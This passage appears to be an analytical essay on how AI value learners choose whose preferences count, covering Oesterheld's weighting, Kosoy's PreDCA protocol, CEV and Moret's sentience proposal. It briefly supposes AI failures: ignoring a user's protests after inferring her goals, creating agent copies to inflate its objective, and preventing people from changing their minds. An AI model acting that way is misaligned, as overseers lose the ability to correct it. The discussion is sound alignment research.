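A small example shows how well this works. Ten cells are each on or off, which allows 1,024 structures. There are two candidate functions, a constant one and one real goal, each with a prior of one half. A chooser with the real goal picks one of the four best structures 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random among the remaining 1,020. A chooser with the constant function picks at random among all 1,024. The probability of the real goal is then 99.6% if the cells contain one of the four best structures and 9% if they contain any other.

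Meaningless structures get less weight, but not zero, and they usually far outnumber purposeful ones. In a world with one purposeful structure and a thousand meaningless ones, the purposeful one would have a weight of about 1 and the others a combined weight of about 91. With a wider choice of goals, much of that combined weight might cancel out, because a stone serves most goals about as badly as it serves their opposites, but whether enough of it cancels depends on the prior.

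The constant functions can cause a problem too. Suppose one of them scores every history as 1. If the robot turned the dog into a heap of dust, the constant function would become more probable for those cells, and the dust would add nearly 1 to the total. The designers could prevent this by allowing only the constant function that scores every history as 0.

### Overlapping bodies, tiny systems and the size of a wish

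Because the sum covers every finite set of cells, it includes the adult many times. One set contains only her body, another contains her body and one cell of air, and so on. If no candidate goal depends on the air, the extra cells are equally improbable under every goal, so their probability cancels out of Bayes' rule. The formula therefore assigns her goal to each larger set with the same probability as to her body alone. Twenty cells of air can be included or left out in about a million combinations, so the formula counts her wishes about a million times.

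This would do no harm if it multiplied everyone's wishes equally, but smaller bodies lie inside more sets. In a world of N cells, a body of b cells lies inside 2^(N − b) sets, so a body ten cells smaller lies inside 1,024 times as many. If the rest of the world is inert, an infant's wishes would outweigh an adult's by an astronomical factor, and a flea's would outweigh both. Sets that contain most of a body complicate the count, but there is no reason to expect them to make it fair. Oesterheld acknowledges that the sum can be infinite and that its value can depend on the order of the terms, but thinks it may still be usable for comparing many histories.

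Tiny systems could outweigh people even if the formula counted each system only once. An adult's body contains about 7 × 10^27 atoms. If each atom had a 1 in 10^20 chance of having a preference, the atoms in one body would count for as much as 70 million people. Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison. This is hard to check because nobody can compute the formula.

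The sum also needs a common unit, because the functions u and 2u express the same preferences but 2u counts for twice as much. Oesterheld sets this problem aside, hoping that it is fair enough to infer everyone's utility function by the same procedure. The procedure isn't fair if its prior favours short descriptions. Writing 10^100 takes only one more digit than writing 10^10, so multiplying a utility function by 10^100 instead of 10^10 makes it about ten times less probable but 10^90 times bigger. Enormous multiples therefore dominate the average, which in general has no finite value.

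Oesterheld mentions confining all utilities to an interval such as 0 to 1 as a possible fix. This works against beings with complicated lives. The adult's scale must cover everything from the worst thing that could happen to her to the best, so having the room at 18 degrees instead of 20 may be worth only 0.001 to her. The thermostat's scale covers only the room temperature, so the same two degrees could be worth 1. If the robot thinks there is a 1% chance that the thermostat has preferences, it gives the thermostat's preference for 20 degrees an expected value of 0.01, ten times the value of hers for 18, and heats the room.

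### Choosing by causal history

Kosoy's measure g comes from a protocol called PreDCA, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance. PreDCA avoids weighing every atom by identifying who could have stopped the AI from being built.

An AI following PreDCA considers many hypotheses about the universe. Each describes the world from outside, with the AI as one part among others. For each hypothesis, the AI does the following:

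1. It finds out which programs are running. A program is running somewhere if the world would look different had the program's output been different.
2. It works out which of these programs are agents and what they want, using g minus the length of the goal.
3. It looks for precursors, which are agents that could have prevented the AI from existing by following some other policy.
4. It classifies each precursor as benign, malign or irrelevant. Humans should come out as benign.
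5. If it finds a malign precursor, it discards the whole hypothesis. Otherwise it combines the utility functions of the human precursors and acts on the result.

The adult is a precursor of the household robot because she could have left it in its box. The engineers who designed it are also precursors, and so is the dog if it could have disabled the robot on the first evening by chewing through the cable.

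The malign precursors are mostly hypothetical. A learner that prefers simple hypotheses may come to suspect that everything it observes is a simulation run by an alien intelligence, because such a simulation can be simpler to describe than the real universe. It would then mistake the alien for its maker and serve the alien's goals. Discarding such hypotheses is meant to prevent this.

Many people could have prevented any given robot from existing, so Kosoy later proposed a way to pick out the user. It uses mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Suppose the robot shows one of 16 symbols at random on its screen. The adult reads the symbol and receives 4 bits. A neighbour hears a beep through the wall for half of the symbols and receives 1 bit. An engineer in another city receives nothing.

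The AI traces such influences outwards from itself and back, and the user is roughly the precursor through whom an influence returns soonest. An adult who answers a message within seconds is therefore nearer than an engineer who reads the log next month. But a dog that barks at the message's beep may be nearer still, so the AI has to classify the dog as irrelevant before it identifies the user.

### Whom PreDCA leaves out

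Kosoy wants the classifier to treat non-human agents in the AI's real past as irrelevant. The robot would then feed the dog only because the adult, or some other human precursor, wants the dog fed. This would be true even if the dog passed every test of agency.

People born after the AI started running can't be precursors either, so the six-month-old infant isn't one if the robot has been running for a year. If the robot was switched on last week, the infant is a precursor only if something the infant could have done, such as screaming all evening, would have stopped the adult from switching it on. A patient who can't move isn't a precursor, because no policy available to them would have stopped anyone. None of this seems relevant to how much a baby's or a patient's wishes matter.

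The AI also uses only the preferences that people had before it existed, so it has no reason to manipulate them. If the robot persuaded the adult to love dusty rooms, it would gain nothing, because it would still be trying to satisfy her earlier preference for clean ones. But if she later became a vegetarian of her own accord, the robot would respect this only as far as her earlier self would have wanted.

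The problem of units remains even when the group is restricted, because an AI that serves several human precursors still has to add up their utility functions. Kosoy suggests normalising the functions from different hypotheses, or choosing the AI's policy by a vote in which each hypothesis is weighted by its probability.

### Kosoy's own doubts, and where the protocol stands

One of Kosoy's three main concerns is that the definition of a precursor may have major conceptual holes. A known difficulty is that if a hypothesis states that the adult switched the robot on, asking what would have happened if she hadn't produces a contradiction. Kosoy suggests examining vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave the adult's choice open.

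The second concern is whether anyone can build a good enough classifier. Kosoy had no concrete plan for one and expected it to need knowledge from outside computer science, such as a rough model of the human brain. This is a large gap, because the classifier determines whether the robot counts the infant's preferences and ignores the dog's.

Finally, an AI that has become confident about who its user is and what she wants will defer to her only as far as the utility function it has inferred requires. If it has made a mistake, her protests may not correct the error. Kosoy thought that better tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning could make this less dangerous.

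*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* renames the protocol "Physicalist Superimitation" and calls it hypothesised. It reports good progress for the hours put in but says that most of the work remains. The protocol rests on *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, and in a later review of that theory Kosoy describes the strongest objection to it as unresolved. The theory contains a monotonicity principle, which roughly means that an agent can never prefer that fewer computations take place. People do have such preferences. For example, they may wish that a certain pain had never occurred. Kosoy wrote that every known solution requires accepting something philosophically strange.

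A more recent review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* finds that there are still more problems ready to work on than researchers to work on them. Kosoy's newer publications include studies of learners that may give several answers to one question and of decisions under imprecise probabilities. These results are part of the programme's mathematical foundations and don't supply the missing classifier.

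### Naming the group in advance

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a goal for an extremely powerful AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, then act where these wishes largely agree. Programmers would start with all the humans alive at the time, and whether to include chimpanzees' wishes later would depend on what those humans' extrapolated wishes favored.

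This list requires no test of agency, so the argument is about whom to include. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, defends the choice of living humans against both wider and narrower groups. Including all mammals might be a mistake, and building that choice into the value learner could make the mistake permanent. If including them is right, well-informed humans will presumably decide to do it anyway. Animals' extrapolated wishes might also be very strange, so someone could care about a squirrel's welfare without wanting the wishes of a vastly more intelligent squirrel to shape the world.

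The article admits that both arguments also support choosing a much narrower group. The people who build the AI could say that including everyone else might be a mistake, that their own extrapolated wishes would include the others if that were right, and that strangers' wishes might turn out to be horrible. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* argues for extrapolating only part of humankind.

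To block this, Arbital relies on an argument about cooperation. "Everyone alive" is a simple group that people can agree on without fighting over who controls the AI. Nonhuman mammals neither fund the project nor get angry about being left out, and the dead can't object to having no vote. But infants and uncontacted tribes can't withdraw their support either. Arbital includes them because ignoring powerless living people seems unkind, because they will live in the resulting future, because their relatives might take offence, and because including them keeps the boundary simple. The first three reasons also apply fairly well to a family dog.

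A commenter on the article doubted that people would converge on equal weight for every living human. The rich might prefer weights based on present influence, and parents of large families might prefer to count future generations. The commenter argued that if the purpose is to avoid conflict, the natural rule is to give each person enough influence to keep them from defecting. That would favour researchers, investors and regulators over everyone else.

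Counting an infant among the systems whose preferences matter may not help it much unless the AI also extrapolates the infant's wishes sensibly. Yudkowsky points out that the idea of growing into an adult comes from a six-month-old's genes and parents, not from its own mind. An AI that gave the infant more knowledge and faster thinking but kept its present goals might turn it into something no parent would recognise. This is one reason Yudkowsky prefers to extrapolate humanity together and let the collective result decide how infants should develop.

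### The case for a wider group

Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, proposes extrapolating the wishes of all sentient beings, including future ones once they exist. Moret starts with two deliberately bad proposals, which would extrapolate only the wishes of the chief executive of the company that builds the AI, or only those of men. Either group might turn out to care deeply about everyone else, but few people would rely on that if they could include everyone from the start. Moret argues that animals are in the same position under CEV, because their interests count only as far as humans care about them.

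Factory farming is also evidence of how much humans care, since people cause enormous suffering there for what Moret considers an almost negligible benefit. Digital minds could be at even greater risk, because they would be easy to copy and perhaps nobody would be sure that they were suffering. Moret therefore wants to include every entity with a "non-negligible chance" of being sentient.

In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, a reader imagined the AI discovering a large population of mildly xenophobic aliens whose combined wishes lead it to kill us. Another reader replied that any AI guided by a group's combined wishes can tyrannise a minority, so CEV has this problem whether or not the group includes non-humans.

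The reply is right that a human group has the same problem. Yudkowsky accepts as a real possibility that 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. Arbital describes a safeguard in which extrapolated versions of the project's contributors get a single yes-or-no vote on the result. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that, given unchecked power, would ignore everyone else. If the contributors reject that too, the AI shuts down. Animals have no vote, so the safeguard helps them only if the contributors care about them.

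Humans can correct a narrow starting group only if they are willing to widen it, and factory farming is a reason to doubt that they would be. But Moret's rule isn't easy to correct either. There are several chickens for every living person, so giving each chicken and person one vote would put chickens in the majority. A value learner could avoid some of this conflict by separating protection from control. The robot can feed the dog and keep it from harm without using the dog's extrapolated preferences to decide what happens to the solar system.

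### A threshold or a weight

A robot deciding whether to include a system can use the same rule as someone who sees a boulder that might be a bear. If E is the loss from wrongly excluding the system and I the loss from wrongly including it, the robot should include it when the probability p that it has preferences is above I / (I + E). The invented numbers below illustrate how much this threshold depends on the decision.

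| Decision | p | E | I | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check on the crying in the next room | 2% | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Give the dog time outdoors | 95% | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| Keep the chatbot running all night | 10% | 20 | 30 | 60% |
| Obey the thermostat against the adult | 0.1% | 5 | 10 | 67% |

The robot should check on the crying even though it is 98% sure that it hears a doll, because checking takes only a short walk. It should turn the chatbot off, although the chatbot is five times as likely as the source of the crying to have preferences. No single threshold gets both decisions right, because a 50% threshold would make the robot ignore the crying and a 1% threshold would make it leave the chatbot on. Moret's "non-negligible chance" is also a single threshold, and nobody has specified its value.

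The learner can weight each system by the probability that it has preferences, rather than either counting it fully or leaving it out. Suppose the adult wants all chatbots off at night, with a strength of 10, and each chatbot, if it wants anything, wants to stay on with the same strength.

| Rule | Adult | One chatbot | Eleven chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include everything above 50% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
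| Include everything above 1% | 10 | 10 | 110 |
| Multiply by the probability | 10 | 1 | 11 |

For one chatbot, the weight seems the most reasonable of the three, but for eleven, it overrules the adult. If the chatbots were unrelated systems, each with an independent 10% chance of having preferences, there would be a 31% chance that none of them had any and the adult gave way to nobody. If they are copies of the same program, either all of them have preferences or none do, so that chance is 90%. The weighted total is 11 in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this difference in risk. A designer who minds being wrong about all of them at once would need to treat copies more cautiously than the formula does.

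### Making agents to order

So far we have considered only systems that already exist. But a value learner can create new ones, and so can anyone who wants to influence it.

Suppose the robot tries to maximise the total satisfaction of everything that exists, weighting each thing's satisfaction by the probability that it has preferences. An hour of housework would raise the adult's satisfaction by 0.1. The robot could instead spend that hour writing a program whose only apparent goal is to keep a counter above zero, and which has a 1% chance of having preferences. Each running copy adds 0.01 to the weighted total, so eleven copies add more than the housework does, and a million add 10,000. Discounting for uncertainty doesn't solve the problem, because the robot can make up for the discount by running more copies.

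niplav describes a version of this involving people. If parents or geneticists could produce children who strongly preferred to have been born, a rule that counts possible people would recommend producing as many as it could, even if they weren't especially happy. A thorough optimiser wouldn't stop at people. The thing that most strongly prefers to exist might be a web of diamond the size of a bacterium.

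A threshold protects better against large numbers, since even a billion systems just below it have no influence. But it gives people a strong incentive to push a system just above it. Suppose a company sells a chatbot that seems to want expensive upgrades. With a threshold of 50%, raising its probability of having preferences from 49% to 51% takes it from no influence to full influence. If influence is weighted by probability instead, the same change adds only 2% of a full share. A learner can guard against faked behaviour by using tests that are hard to fool in different ways and keeping their details from the systems' makers.

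### Defences based on time

Under PreDCA, the AI gains nothing by making new agents, because nothing it makes can be its precursor. Kosoy requires the user to be a precursor even when the AI identifies its user by nearness, since the AI could otherwise build a new agent, place it closer than the adult and call it the user.

Attackers could still interfere with the evidence about the past. A reader of one summary of PreDCA suggested that someone might destroy records of what the user did, or plant false ones. The summary's author expected that an AI powerful enough to be dangerous would reconstruct the truth from the many traces events leave. The reader wasn't convinced, because blowing up enough things at once might destroy more evidence than anyone could recover. Neither had a bound on how much evidence would survive.

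Moret wants to include future beings among those whose preferences the AI serves. But an AI that aimed to satisfy everyone who will exist after it acts could fill the world with digital minds that are easy to please. Moret therefore proposes that the AI serve only the beings that exist at each moment and add new ones once they exist. When existing beings form their wishes about whom to create, they know that any new beings will be added.

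This stops the AI from choosing its own constituents, but existing constituents could still add new ones who agree with them. Suppose 100 beings decide by majority vote, and 51 of them favour some policy. Those 51 could ask for 1,000 new minds that favour it too. The next vote would be 1,051 to 49, and the minority would have little chance of ever winning. CEV isn't a plain majority vote, but any rule that gives new members influence faces some version of this problem. Making creators split their vote with the minds they create would remove the advantage, but parents would then lose influence with every child.

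niplav gives an even purer case, a preference that there be as many physical copies of that same preference as possible. If even one existing system has it, and the learner keeps admitting new members, the universe could end up full of copies. The remedy niplav considers is to fix the list of preferences at a single time. This has a cost that niplav also notes. A stable preference usually includes a wish for its own continuation, so a helper that serves only existing preferences has a reason to stop people from changing their minds.

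A fixed group can still be vulnerable to members who threaten the rest. Arbital records a problem that Thomas Cederborg found in one scheme for combining people's wishes. Everyone bargains, and if the bargaining fails, a randomly chosen person gets to decide everything. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for the others, which would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. For an ordinary person, the expected value of failed bargaining is

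0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

An outcome worth nothing is better than that, so the 1% could demand nearly everything in exchange for not creating the hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject the scheme. Someone who wanted to exploit such a learner would also need to create only a few agents with sufficiently terrible wishes, rather than a majority.

Setting a date also gives people a reason to act before it arrives. If everyone alive on a certain day gets a share, a group can gain influence by having more children before then. If chatbots count, a company can do the same by starting a million of them the night before.
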